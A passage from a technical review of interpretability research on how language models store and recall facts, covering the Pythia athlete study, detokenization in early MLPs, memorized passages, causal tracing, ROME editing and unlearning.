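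The number of induction heads also depends on the architecture. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) describes models with a dedicated copying component. On random sequences of 128 tokens, 4 heads in the rest of the network qualified as induction heads by an attention test, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The models with the component also copied these sequences better.

Even in ordinary models, copying may be a small part of how attention uses earlier text. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) examined a set of heads that read earlier parts of novels. Only about a tenth of the attention these heads didn't place on sinks was for induction, copying from earlier occurrences, or structural operations such as matching quotes and brackets.

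## When early layers are treated as a memorized lookup table

The vector at the end of a name has to support recalling facts about the person as well as copying. After "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", Pythia 2.8B predicts "basketball". Neither "Michael" nor "Jordan" alone identifies the player, so the model has to combine the two tokens and retrieve a fact memorized in training. In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) tried to work out how the early MLPs do this. They mostly failed, and concluded that analysts can leave these layers unexplained, much as they already do with the embedding matrix $W_E$.

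### The argument for leaving them unexplained

Their case rests on four claims:

1. The early layers turn the tokens of a name into a multi-token embedding that holds attributes such as the person's sport and hardly depends on the text before the name.
2. Getting from a name to a sport takes memorization. Knowing that Tim Duncan plays basketball doesn't help anyone work out that George Brett plays baseball.
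3. A network that only memorizes has no meaningful intermediate steps, so the one available description of what it computes is the full table of inputs and outputs.
4. Looking up facts seems to be all that the early MLPs do at a name, so an analyst who skips them and studies the finished embeddings loses little.

The claim about intermediate steps needs the most defense. The Google DeepMind team distinguishes microfeatures, which describe a single example ("is Michael Jordan"), from macrofeatures, which many examples share ("first name is George"). If some macrofeature of the names helped to predict the sport, the task wouldn't be pure memorization. So in pure memorization, every intermediate state represents either macrofeatures that don't help predict the sport or an arbitrary mixture of microfeatures. A neuron might output 3 for LeBron James and 1 for Aaron Judge only because the outputs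 of all the neurons then add up to the right sports. The network is therefore a sum of small lookup tables, one for each neuron.

Almost by definition, any network restricted to a finite set of inputs can be described as a lookup table, so the existence of such a description doesn't help identify memorization. The team's own example is a classifier of handwritten digits restricted to 70,000 images. An analyst could write out its table, but if the classifier generalizes, features such as edges may describe it better. Whether a table is the best available description of Pythia's early MLPs is therefore an empirical question.

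### The athlete study

The researchers gave Pythia 2.8B one example about golf followed by a prompt like the one about Michael Jordan. They used 1,500 athletes who play baseball, basketball or American football and kept only those for whom the model put more than 50% probability on the right sport. This filter favors lucky guesses. If the model guessed at random for 1,000 athletes it didn't know, about 333 guesses would be right, and the 50% threshold would remove only some of them.

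Google DeepMind then simplified the model step by step. Most of the answer reaches the end of the prompt through a few attention heads that attend to the last token of the name, especially head 20 in layer 16. Multiplying this head's OV matrix by the unembedding vectors of the three sports gives a linear readout that needs no training. The researchers applied this readout at the name and removed more and more of the network before it.

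| What remains of the model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything (the filter guarantees this result) | 100% |
| Layers 0 to 15, then the readout | 98% |
| Layers 0 to 6, then the readout | About 90% |
| The same, with only the name as input and no attention after layer 1 | 85% |
| Two-token names only, as a sum of two vectors passed through MLPs 2 to 6 | 86% |

The last two rows cover different sets of names, so the final step didn't improve the model. Guessing among three sports would give about 33%.

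In the last row, even the first two layers reduce to lookups. Pythia's first MLP sees only the current token, and the second turned out to matter little for the sport. The researchers also fixed each head's attention from the surname to the first name at its average. For a first name $t_1$ and surname $t_2$, the input to MLP 2 is then, leaving out rescaling,

$$x = \underbrace{e(t_2)}_{\text{surname}} + \underbrace{W_E[t_1]\,A_0 + e(t_1)\,A_1}_{\text{first name}} + b, \qquad e(t) = W_E[t] + \mathrm{MLP}_0(W_E[t])$$

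where $A_0$ and $A_1$ add up the OV matrices of the heads in layers 0 and 1, weighted by their average attention, and $b$ is a constant. Each name token contributes one row from a table, and there are separate tables for first names and surnames, so the model can tell "Duncan" the first name from "Duncan" the surname. Nothing in $x$ yet depends on the combination. The five MLPs have to supply that.

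This is good evidence for a multi-token embedding in this task, but it comes from one model and one kind of fact with three possible values, and the simplified circuit gets about one name in seven wrong. The researchers also expect the model to add context to these vectors in real text. In their truncation test on ordinary text, the early layers used some distant context, which weakens the claim that they only look things up.

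### Why one step wasn't enough

The team calls the simplest account of the five MLPs single-step detokenization. A single neuron can detect a combination of two tokens. If $m$ is 1 when the first name is Michael and $j$ is 1 when the surname is Jordan, then $\max(0,\, m + j - 1)$ is 1 only for Michael Jordan. The model could use fewer neurons if each responded to several athletes and overlapping neurons together picked out the right sport, much as they did for "social security". On this account, each neuron reads the name tokens and writes the facts directly, so one wide MLP could replace all five.

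Google DeepMind reports three results against it:

- The MLPs depend on each other. Replacing what one MLP passes to a later one with its average lowered performance, especially on paths that start at MLP 2.
- Different facts use different neurons. The researchers removed neurons one at a time and measured the effect on nine facts about Michael Jordan. If the neurons detected the name and wrote everything the model knows about him, the same ones should matter for every fact. The correlations were very low, except between the year of his NBA draft and the year of an Olympic appearance.
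- Most neurons that write the sport don't detect the combination themselves. For a neuron's activation $E$, the quantity $E_{MJ} - E_{M} - E_{J} + E_{0}$ compares the full name with names that share only "Michael", only "Jordan", or neither. It is 0 if the two tokens just add up and positive if the neuron responds to the combination. The part of this quantity that arose inside the neurons writing directly to head 20 in layer 16 was typically 23% of the total, so earlier neurons must have supplied much of the rest.

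The first result is the weakest of the three. If MLP 2 only doubled the surname's vector, later MLPs would come to depend on the doubling, and replacing MLP 2's output with an average would do damage even though MLP 2 had combined nothing. The third result avoids this problem, but it required many choices about filtering and averaging. Together, the three results make a single step very unlikely.

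### What remained of "hash and lookup"

The team's second hypothesis was that the first few MLPs scramble each name into a nearly unique direction, as a hash function would, and that later ones map these directions to facts. There is a good reason to scramble. Suppose a neuron with weights $w$ reads the plain sum of the first-name and surname vectors. Then

$$w \cdot x_{\text{Michael Jordan}} + w \cdot x_{\text{Tim Duncan}} = w \cdot x_{\text{Michael Duncan}} + w \cdot x_{\text{Tim Jordan}}$$

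If both terms on the left exceed the neuron's threshold, at least one on the right does too. A neuron that fires for basketball players would therefore also have to fire for a made-up name.

To measure scrambling, the researchers took two known names, swapped their surnames, and compared the average MLP output for the real pair with the average for the swapped pair. On a scale where 0 means the two averages coincide and 1 means the swapped names are no closer than arbitrary ones, most MLPs scored 0.6 to 0.7. With randomly shuffled weights, they scored 0.2 to 0.4, so training increased the scrambling.

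These layers contain information about sports, which a pure hash would not. A linear probe on $x$ already reached about 50% accuracy, and accuracy rose fairly smoothly through the five MLPs, with a larger step at layer 5. MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unknown ones, which a hash that ignores the training data couldn't produce. This left a mixed hypothesis, in which early MLPs both scramble names and start to add facts. The researchers found it very hard to test because almost any result fits it.

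They did find one meaningful unit, neuron 6045 in layer 5, which fires more for baseball players. It separates them from other athletes with an AUROC of 0.89, and replacing its output with an average raised the model's loss on baseball players from 0.167 to 0.284. Part of its role is to amplify baseball information already present in its input, but it still reached an AUROC of 0.83 with that information removed. On Wikipedia text, it also fired on the word "External" in "External Links". The neuron is consistent with the argument about memorization, because it represents the answer itself and the argument rules out only helpful features that come before the answer. Still, searching inside the lookup can uncover a meaningful unit.

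### A table with no list of rows

An analyst can print all of the roughly 50,000 rows of the embedding matrix, but a table for strings of tokens would have an unlimited number of rows. Nanda and colleagues accept that this makes it useless to call a whole language model a lookup table, so they restrict the inputs to the names of known people and things, which are far fewer.

Limiting the table to names the model knows makes it finite, but nobody has a list of those names, so an analyst can't tell when the table is complete. The rest of the network also has to handle names outside the table. About 100 first names and 100 surnames give 10,000 combinations, nearly all of them unknown to the model, and the early layers produce a vector for each. Later layers seem to need a signal that separates known names from unknown ones. The second MLP, which the simplified circuit leaves out, appears to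 help the later heads detect whether a name belongs to an athlete at all. A usable table would therefore need a rule for unknown names, which is a form of generalization.

Nanda and colleagues also concede that without understanding the mechanism, it may be hard to check whether every fact the MLPs add has been found. They suggest measuring how much of the model's performance on typical text the known facts recover. This would be a good test of the boundary that doesn't require understanding the MLPs.

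### Whether there is nothing to find

The researchers spent six to seven person-months of full-time work on the project, but say they can't rule out further structure. They studied 1,500 facts in a circuit of about 50,000 neurons, so many different accounts of the neurons would fit the data. They also studied models with one or two MLP layers that had memorized random labels for pairs of integers. They knew every fact these models had memorized, but found them no easier to interpret.

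About a year later, Nanda called the project's results "fairly negative" in a comment. Nanda still trusted the analysis of the circuit, but saw the outcome as a reason to give up on fully reverse-engineering networks and to try other methods, such as transcoders. A transcoder replaces an MLP with a larger network whose units are easier to interpret. Since then, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) has found that MLP neurons give as sparse a description of a model's computation as sparse autoencoders do. That makes it more reasonable to look for structure neuron by neuron, although it doesn't show that the early layers' lookup has any.

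A lookup can also have an understandable mechanism when its contents are random. Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, wrote down MLP weights that store any list of facts, without training. Each fact $i$ has a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. The first weights are random, and the output weights add up one term per fact, so that

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) \approx \sum_i (k_i \cdot x)^2\, v_i$$

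The formula weights each stored fact's value by the squared similarity between that fact's key and the input. If the input is the key of fact 1, and the other keys have a similarity of 0.1 with it, the right value gets a weight of 1 and each of the others gets 0.01. Two names that share one of their two tokens might have a similarity of 0.5, which squaring reduces to 0.25, so the formula does part of what hashing was supposed to do. For randomly spread keys and values, the number of facts it can store grows with the number of parameters at the best possible rate.

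The individual neurons in this MLP are random and have no meaning, as expected from the argument about memorization. But the formula explains how the MLP finds each answer and which facts it is likely to confuse, which the table alone cannot do. The Google DeepMind team allows for explanations like this, which describe how a lookup works without giving meaning to its steps, but it had no good way to search for them.

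It is less clear whether trained MLPs work like this. Garcia and colleagues prove that any MLP equals a sum of votes from stored examples, given a suitable measure of similarity. But the proof is an algebraic identity that holds whatever the MLP has learned, and it needs at least as many examples as the MLP has neurons. The proof wouldn't apply to the athlete study, which had 1,500 athletes and about 10,000 neurons per layer. Trained MLPs also stored more facts than the hand-built ones, so they may use a better method.

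Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, describe another arrangement, in which the vector for a person already contains every answer. They trained small one-layer transformers on random facts about $N$ subjects under $R$ relations, such as birthplace and occupation. Each subject's learned embedding was roughly a sum of $R$ vectors, one per answer, and the MLP selected the one for the relation being queried. They then froze the MLP and gave the subjects new embeddings, built the same way for entirely different facts. The MLP answered correctly without retraining, so it had learned to select answers rather than memorize facts. They prove that a number of embedding dimensions proportional to $R \log N$ is enough.

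These subjects were single tokens. Ravfogel and colleagues suggest that for names of several tokens, such vectors might form in intermediate layers, which would make them multi-token embeddings. If so, an analyst could explain everything after the boundary as selection, but the layers the analyst chose to skip would still contain the memorized part.

### Rules of thumb and memorized exceptions

Finding an athlete's sport isn't quite pure memorization, since the summed name vectors give 50% accuracy. Some surnames belong to one famous player, and others hint at a nationality, which makes some sports more likely. The Google DeepMind team calls this "memorisation with rules of thumb" and compares it to English plurals, where adding "s" usually works but "children" has to be memorized. Where rules help, a network may well contain meaningful intermediate features. The team set these effects aside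 because they can't account for the accuracy Pythia reaches. That is fair for athletes, but for other attributes, such as a person's native language, rules might account for most of the accuracy.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, studied the extreme case, where a rule is perfect and the model has to memorize exceptions. They trained a four-layer transformer to add four-digit numbers and gave it wrong answers for 5% of the 40,000 training examples. The model first learned to add, and at that stage it gave correct answers even for the examples with wrong labels. Later it memorized the wrong labels. Even then, the logit lens on layer 2 (counting from 0) found the correct first digit for about half of these examples and the memorized digit for only about 10%. In layer 3, the last layer, the memorized digit almost completely replaced the correct one.

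Individual neurons changed little. For "3536+4028=6108", where the true sum is 7564, the most influential neuron's activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18, but its broader activation pattern stayed much the same. Restoring the activations from before memorization made the model lose many of its memorized answers, but it still added correctly.

Du and colleagues also conclude that the model doesn't store exceptions in a lookup table. They reason that a lookup would fail if any part of its key were missing, but removing important attention heads usually harmed memorized answers less than it harmed correct reasoning. As with split words, this is evidence only against a table that needs an exact match. The model could still use a soft lookup, such as the sum of votes.

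In this model, the lower layers did the understandable arithmetic and the highest layer added the memorized exceptions. An analyst who placed the input boundary after the early layers, treating them as an opaque lookup table, would miss the arithmetic and still have to deal with the memorization. The models were tiny and trained on a single task, so large language models may divide the work differently.

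### Memorized passages and predictable text

Recalling an attribute differs from reciting a passage because a model can state an attribute, such as Jordan's sport, in many wordings, but has to produce one exact sequence to recite a software license. Some exact continuations look like recitation but need little memorization, because the model can follow a pattern in the passage, such as counting upward or repeating a line of code.

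In *Localizing Paragraph Memorization in Language Models*, Stoehr, Gordon and colleagues (2024) found 442 memorized passages in GPT-Neo 125M, which has 12 layers. Each passage was 100 tokens long, and the model produced the last 50 tokens exactly when given the first 50. They computed gradients, which measure how much a small change to each weight would change the model's loss on a passage. Gradients in the lower layers were larger for memorized passages than for other passages. Head 2 in layer 1 stood out most. It attends mainly to rare words, such as "Washington" or "email", which could help to identify a passage.

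Retraining only the 0.1% of weights with the largest gradients made the model forget these passages at least as well as retraining all the weights did, while retraining a random 0.1% didn't work. But memorization was still spread over many layers. Gradients also show where a change would disrupt the recitation, which need not be where the model stores the text, so head 2 might only supply the key for looking it up.

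In one passage, replacing one word, "email", about 20 tokens before the continuation made the model produce 45 fewer correct tokens. Whatever identifies the passage depends on words scattered across the prompt, so a table of names or words at the boundary can't account for the drop.

Dentan, Buscaldi and Vanier (2025), in *Guess or Recall?*, argue that the low-layer result mostly reflects predictable text. They took 64-token samples that Pythia models complete exactly from the first 32 tokens, and trained image-recognition networks to classify the samples by their attention patterns. An existing scheme with four classes fit these patterns poorly. Its weakest class had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 64.7%. A scheme with three classes reached at least 89.0% for each:

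| Class | Definition | Most distinctive layers in Pythia 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess | The first half largely determines the second | Lower layers, with a peak at layer 5 of 36 (6 in their count) |
| Recall | Other text that the model completes exactly | Last few layers |
| Non-memorized | Text that the model doesn't complete exactly | Middle layers |

In the lower layers, the attention patterns for guessed text were diagonal stripes, which appear when a text repeats itself. In the last layers, each token in recalled text attended to the few before it. Dentan and colleagues also found that 54% of the samples in the GPT-Neo study were code, which is often predictable.

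Some of this result follows from the definitions, because the guess class relies partly on ROUGE, a measure of overlap between texts, and overlap between the two halves produces diagonal stripes. The method also covers only attention in Pythia models. It shows which layers distinguish the classes rather than which layers the model needs. Repeating the gradient analysis on the GPT-Neo passages without the code would test the explanation directly.

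Random sequences avoid the problem because they can't be guessed. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026), in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, trained transformers on 100,000 random strings of 100 bits, some of which appeared far more often than others. The models stored about 0.5 to 1 bit per parameter. When the researchers replaced all the strings with new ones halfway through training, the models learned the new set much faster than the first. The largest one-layer models memorized some new strings after one exposure.

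In the one-layer models, the attention heads and the MLP had different functions. After training on the second set of strings, a model had forgotten the first. When Nguyen and colleagues restored its old MLP weights but kept the new attention weights, it recalled strings from the first set at a rate above chance. So the MLP had stored the strings, and the attention heads must have supplied keys that still worked after training on different data. A linear classifier could also identify which of 1,000 unfamiliar strings the model was processing more than 80% of the time from the attention output, but less than 50% of the time from the MLP output.

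This is a case of pure memorization, but part of the mechanism still has a general explanation. The heads turn the unstructured strings into keys in a structured way, which the model reuses for strings it has never seen. The athlete circuit may divide in a similar place. Its key is the sum of two name vectors that enters MLP 2, which an analyst can write down exactly, and only MLPs 2 through 6 remain unexplained. If the same is true for other kinds of names, the unexplained part could run from the end of layer 1 to the end of layer 6, instead of starting at the embedding.

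## Where knowledge is located once early layers count as input

By the end of layer 6 in Pythia 2.8B, the vector at "Jordan" already indicates that Michael Jordan plays basketball. One analyst might say that the early MLPs store this fact. Another, who starts the explanation after layer 6, might say that the fact is part of the input representation of the name and that attention later reads it out. Both can describe the same run of the same model, so part of the disagreement about where models keep their knowledge is only about wording, while the rest can be tested.

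### What the two descriptions predict

Let $v(s)$ be the vector at the last token of a name $s$, taken at the input boundary, and let $q$ be what the prompt asks about it. The model's answer is then roughly

$$\text{answer} = g(v(s),\, q)$$

where $g$ stands for everything after the boundary. The storage description is about the weights that produce $v(s)$. The input description takes $v(s)$ as given and explains $g$. They conflict only if each also makes a claim about the model.

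| Observation | "The MLPs store the fact" | "The fact is part of the input" |
|---|---|---|
| Removing early MLP outputs at the name ruins recall | Expected | Expected |
| Blocking later attention to the name ruins recall | Expected | Expected |
| A fact sits in the same few layers however the prompt words it | Expected | No prediction |
| The name's vector holds the answer before the model reads the question | Not required | Expected |
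| Layers after the boundary need no knowledge of their own | Not required | Expected |

The order of words matters for the fourth row. In "Beats Music is owned by", the vector at "Music" can't depend on the question, because the question comes later and information only flows forward. If the vector holds the answer, it must hold the answers to many other questions too. In "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the question comes first, so the vector at "Merkel" might hold only the answer the prompt asks for.

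### Causal tracing

Much of the evidence for storage in MLPs comes from causal tracing, a form of activation patching that Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*. Causal tracing works as follows for the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle".

1. Run the prompt normally and save every hidden state.
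2. Run it again with random noise added to the embeddings of the name's tokens. The noise has three times the standard deviation of ordinary embeddings, so "Seattle" usually becomes much less likely.
3. Repeat the noisy run, but put back the saved state at one position and one layer, then let the rest of the model continue.

The effect of a state $h$ is the probability it recovers:

$$\text{effect}(h) = P_{\text{noisy, } h \text{ restored}}(\text{Seattle}) - P_{\text{noisy}}(\text{Seattle})$$

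Across 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single state at the last token of the name, around layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Restoring MLP outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. The exact layer is less certain for the MLP and attention figures. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) explains that researchers restore a window of neighboring layers at once because one layer's contribution is too small to have much effect.

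We would expect recovery at the last token of the name if the state there contained "Seattle", but also if it contained only "Space Needle". The noise destroys the name, and once the name is restored, the remaining 32 or so layers can still look up the city. The depth of the effect doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Busigin and Pinter's patches in GPT-2 XL recovered most of a word at layer 7 when it was split into two fragments and at layer 17 when it was split into four, so the model might be finishing a name of several tokens around layer 15.

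Meng and colleagues ran a second test in which they restored a state as before, but froze all the MLP outputs at that token at their noisy values so that the MLPs couldn't respond to the restored state. States from the lowest layers then lost their effect, while states from higher layers kept most of it. Freezing attention instead produced no such contrast. The middle MLPs must therefore turn the early state into something that later layers can use. This could be the fact, or it could be the finished name if attention heads or MLPs at later positions can get from the name to the fact. Running the same test while measuring whether the model can repeat the *name* would show whether the name is complete some layers before the answer is. Tracing only single-token names, which need no joining, would be another useful control.

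The layer that causal tracing identifies also depends on the rest of the sentence. Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) built *KnowledgeDebugger*, a tool for such experiments, and tried it on a few facts in GPT-2 XL. For the Eiffel Tower, the tracing effect peaked at layer 16 with "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of" and at layer 20 with "The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in". Both prompts start with the same words, so the states at "Tower" are identical in the normal runs. Apart from randomness in the noise, the four-layer shift must come from how later tokens use those states. These are only a few examples, but they count against treating the peak layer as the place where a fact is stored.

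Causal tracing gives similar results for diffusion language models, which fill in masked words and let every token attend to every other. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* reports an early site at the last token of the name, mainly in the MLPs, in all four models it covers. In one such model, LLaDA-8B, *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) finds that restoring only layers 0 to 8 at the name recovers most of the MLP effect. The last token's importance is a little surprising, because these models could also assemble the name at other tokens. But causal tracing still can't distinguish assembling the name from retrieving the fact.

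### How the name's vector gains attributes

Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, studied what the vector at a name contains. They used about 1,200 prompts each for GPT-2 XL and GPT-J, all of which the model completed correctly. For each name, they collected words from related Wikipedia paragraphs, leaving out common words and word fragments. They applied the logit lens to a vector and measured the "attributes rate", the share of its top 50 tokens that were in this collection.

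| Vector | GPT-2 XL | GPT-J |
|---|---|---|
| Mean of the name's raw embeddings | 4.1% | 11.5% |
| Best single raw embedding in the name | 19.3% | 28.6% |
| Last token of the name, upper layers | Nearly 50% | Nearly 50% |

Out of 50 tokens, the mean embedding gives about two related words in GPT-2 XL and six in GPT-J, while the later state gives up to 25. In GPT-2 XL, the increase is about twelvefold over the mean embedding but only 2.6-fold over the best single embedding. The mean may blur useful information, while taking the best token favors names that contain an informative word, such as "Roman" in "Roman Republic". With either baseline, the layers add a good deal of information to the raw embeddings.

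However, a word related to the subject isn't necessarily a fact about it. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". The logit lens is also less reliable in early layers, which could exaggerate the increase.

To find out which components add these words, Geva and colleagues set the MLP outputs at the last token of the name to zero for ten layers in a row. Doing this in the early layers lowered the attributes rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL by about 88%. Removing attention outputs lowered it by less than 30%. The MLPs matter more, but the earliest of these windows include the MLPs that join the name's fragments and the first MLP, from which later layers seem to read the token's identity. Zeroing these MLPs could stop the model from recognizing the name, and it would then lose the related words too.

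They call the next step attribute extraction. When they stopped the final token from attending to the name in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words reduced it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. The final token thus seems to receive information from the rest of the question first and from the name afterwards. For 68.2% of the prompts in GPT-2 XL, at least one attention block produced a vector at the final position whose top token was the answer, while MLPs did this for 31.3%.

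This fits the description in which attention reads the fact out of the name's vector, but the step is less simple than "reads out" suggests. In the name's own vector, the answer had an average rank of about 1,000 in the vocabulary, and attention raised it to first place. Some of the knowledge may even be in the attention weights. For 30.2% of these extractions in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, Geva and colleagues found a head whose OV matrix, applied to one of the name's raw embeddings, ranks the answer among its top ten tokens. The heads read a later state, so a map computed from raw embeddings is only approximate. But if even some of these maps contribute to the model's answers, the last row of the first table is wrong for those facts, because components after the boundary have knowledge of their own.

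### Damage to the name can look like damage to the fact

The capital-cities experiment by Kaplan and colleagues shows how easily an analyst could mistake MLPs that help identify a country for MLPs that store its capital. When country names were split into fragments, removing the MLP outputs that resembled the name cut Llama 2 7B's accuracy on capitals from 88% to 41%, while removing random outputs cut it to 74%. Accuracy was 95% with the names left whole, so the split itself did little harm. Kaplan and colleagues selected the outputs for their resemblance to the country name, so removing them more likely kept the model from identifying the country. An analyst who saw only the drop to 41% might instead conclude that those MLPs store the capitals.

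That explanation isn't certain, since one MLP output can point toward "France" and also contain something about Paris. A good check would be to remove the same layers' outputs when the country is a single token. The name is then available from the start, so accuracy should stay fairly high if the outputs mainly carry the name, and fall about as far as it does for multi-token names if they also carry the capital. In models with a separate lookup table for short phrases, researchers can turn the table off and see which facts disappear, but an ordinary MLP has no separate table to turn off.

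Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) come closer to separating the two stages in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*. For 2,000 facts each in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, they froze the vectors at the name after a chosen layer, so that all later layers received the same vectors. The earliest layer at which they could do this and still get the right answer averaged 4.6 in Llama and 8.0 in Qwen. After that layer, the model needs no further processing at the name, which is good support for an input boundary at about that depth. It doesn't show that the vector contains the answer, though, since later layers could still use the name to find the fact. Most of the prompts also put the question before the name, so even if the vector did contain the answer, it might contain only the answer to that question.

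Hochman and colleagues then used Patchscopes to try to read the full name from the layers that had produced each vector. They succeeded in only 12.9% of cases in Llama and 9.1% in Qwen. They infer that a model can retrieve a fact without first forming a readable representation of the name. If so, the usual account, in which the model first assembles the name and then looks up the fact, is too simple. The model could have guessed some facts from part of a name, since "Merkel" alone suggests German. Patchscopes may also have missed many names. Llama 2 7B could repeat 77.4% of split words from at least one layer, but Hochman and colleagues tried only the few, mostly early, layers involved in each fact.

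Another of their experiments tests the boundary almost directly. They gave the finished vector to all later layers and replaced the name's vectors in all earlier layers with those of a different name. Llama then failed on 44.5% of facts and Qwen on 56.1%. The finished vector isn't enough for about half the facts, apparently because later tokens also use something they read from the name before the boundary. Part of the failure could come from interference, because the earlier layers were sending information about the wrong name. Replacing the name's vectors in those layers with an average would show how much.

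In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) makes the stronger claim that the late arrival of the answer is "delayed routing, not delayed knowledge". In prompts such as "The capital of France is", Agarwal replaced the state at "France" with the state at "Japan" from another run. In the early and middle layers of four models, this changed the answer to "Tokyo" or its equivalent 90 to 100% of the time. In late layers the rate fell to 2 to 4%, and copying the state at the final token worked instead. The switch came at layers 20 to 22 of 32 in Llama 3 8B.

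The early successes don't support the second half of that conclusion. Swapping the states at layer 0 or 1 does little more than replace one word with another, so it would work even if the model looked up the capital at layer 19. The experiment does provide an upper limit, because Llama 3 8B has read the necessary information from the country's name by about layer 22. Llama 3.1 8B finishes processing at the name by about layer 5, so there may be some 15 layers in which the vector is ready and later tokens can still read it.

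### Editing a fact

If causal tracing finds where a fact is, changing the weights there should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory that maps keys to values. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME takes as the key $k_*$ the MLP's internal activations at the end of the name, averaged over texts with different beginnings. It then searches for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the weights to

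$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - W k_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

where $C$ describes how keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$, and including $C$ keeps the disturbance to other keys small. Averaging over different beginnings is itself a word-level assumption, because it treats the activations at the end of a name as mostly independent of the text before it.

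In GPT-2 XL, 99.8% of such edits to a middle MLP worked on a standard set of questions. This shows that the MLP *can* supply a fact when it receives a name, but not that it supplied the original fact.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) used ROME to edit 652 facts in GPT-J at nine layers and checked whether each edit worked better at layers where tracing had found a larger effect for that fact. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. At layer 6, the usual choice for GPT-J, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13).

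Edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict, and much of the 94.7% must reflect the last layer. But the result held with other measures of success, such as whether the edit carried over to rephrased prompts, and for other editing goals, including erasing a fact. Across all of these, tracing explained at most 3.2% more of the variance.

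Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing where states carry information is a different task from finding where an edit is most effective. This is unsurprising under the input description, because if later layers read the finished vector at the name, any MLP that writes to that vector beforehand can override what the others wrote. An edit can also work by a different route from ordinary recall. In one of Benz and colleagues' examples, GPT-2 XL's original answer about Elon Musk's birthplace, "South Africa", began to appear at layer 39. After a ROME edit at layer 17, the new answer, "Germany", was already the top token at layer 24.

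More recent work supports Hase and colleagues on the practical question. Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026), in *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, tried editing each fact at every layer in GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, and found that one fixed layer per model and dataset usually did almost as well as the best layer for each fact. The gaps were largest on a set of biographical texts, where in Gemma 3 the best layer for each fact averaged 93.0% accuracy, the fixed layer 85.4%, and the layer chosen by causal tracing 68.2%. If each fact had its own location that mattered for editing, a fixed layer should do worse than this. More likely, editing depends on the stage of processing, which is at a similar depth for most names.

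Even so, researchers still choose layers by causal tracing. *Moir* (2026) does so for six models and takes a concentrated effect as a sign that facts are highly localized. Tracing now has little support as a way to choose where to edit, but the reason it fails is less settled. Hochman and colleagues suggest redundancy as a reason. For about 80% of their facts, they found a second set of layers that could also produce a usable vector, ending around layer 14 in Llama and 18 in Qwen. However, they found these routes by blocking others, and they note that the model may not use them in normal runs.

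### Removing a fact so that it stays removed

An edit can succeed on one prompt but leave the old fact intact for others. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue that the choice of layers to edit affects whether this happens. They changed which sport Gemma 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B associate with each of 16 or 64 athletes by retraining only selected parts of each model. In one case these were the "fact lookup" MLPs, in the layers where a linear probe's accuracy at identifying the sport rises fastest. In others they were chosen by causal tracing and related methods, which rank components by their effect on the output.

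After training on prompts like those in the athlete study, only the edits to the lookup MLPs carried over well to multiple-choice questions about the same athletes, with an advantage of more than 40 points over the other selections. Each edited model was then retrained on the true sports of half the athletes and tested on the other half. Up to 63% of the old answers returned after edits based on causal tracing, compared with about 20% after edits to the lookup MLPs. Probes could also still read the original sport almost perfectly from early layers after the tracing-based edits.

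This is compatible with the findings of Hase and colleagues, who mostly measured whether an edit worked at all, while Guo and colleagues measured whether it worked in other formats and survived retraining. Both descriptions predict Guo and colleagues' result. If the model uses the same vector at the name to answer many kinds of question, changing that vector should change all the answers, while changing a later component should affect only the formats that use it.

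The advantage was smaller in other cases, such as changing the sport of every basketball player at once, where most selections did about equally well. A model can make that change with a general rule about basketball, without changing its information about each player. It would also be useful to know whether the model keeps the edited athletes' other attributes, such as their teams and birthplaces. If those changed too, the training may have damaged the model's recognition of the name instead of replacing one fact.

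### Facts about names that are not in the prompt

An input representation can hold facts only about names that appear in the input. To complete "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", the model has to find John Lennon and then Yoko Ono, but the prompt doesn't mention Lennon. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) studied such two-step questions in *Hopping Too Late*, excluding those a model could answer from only part of the prompt.

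Reading the states at "Imagine" with Patchscopes revealed the intermediate name, here Lennon, in 41 to 78% of cases across six models. In Llama 2 7B, when the question was answered correctly, the name first appeared around layer 9 on average, and the final answer first appeared at the end of the prompt around layer 16. By the time Lennon appears, the stream has already passed the early MLPs that would normally add facts about the name. The second step must therefore get the fact from later layers, which may not store it.

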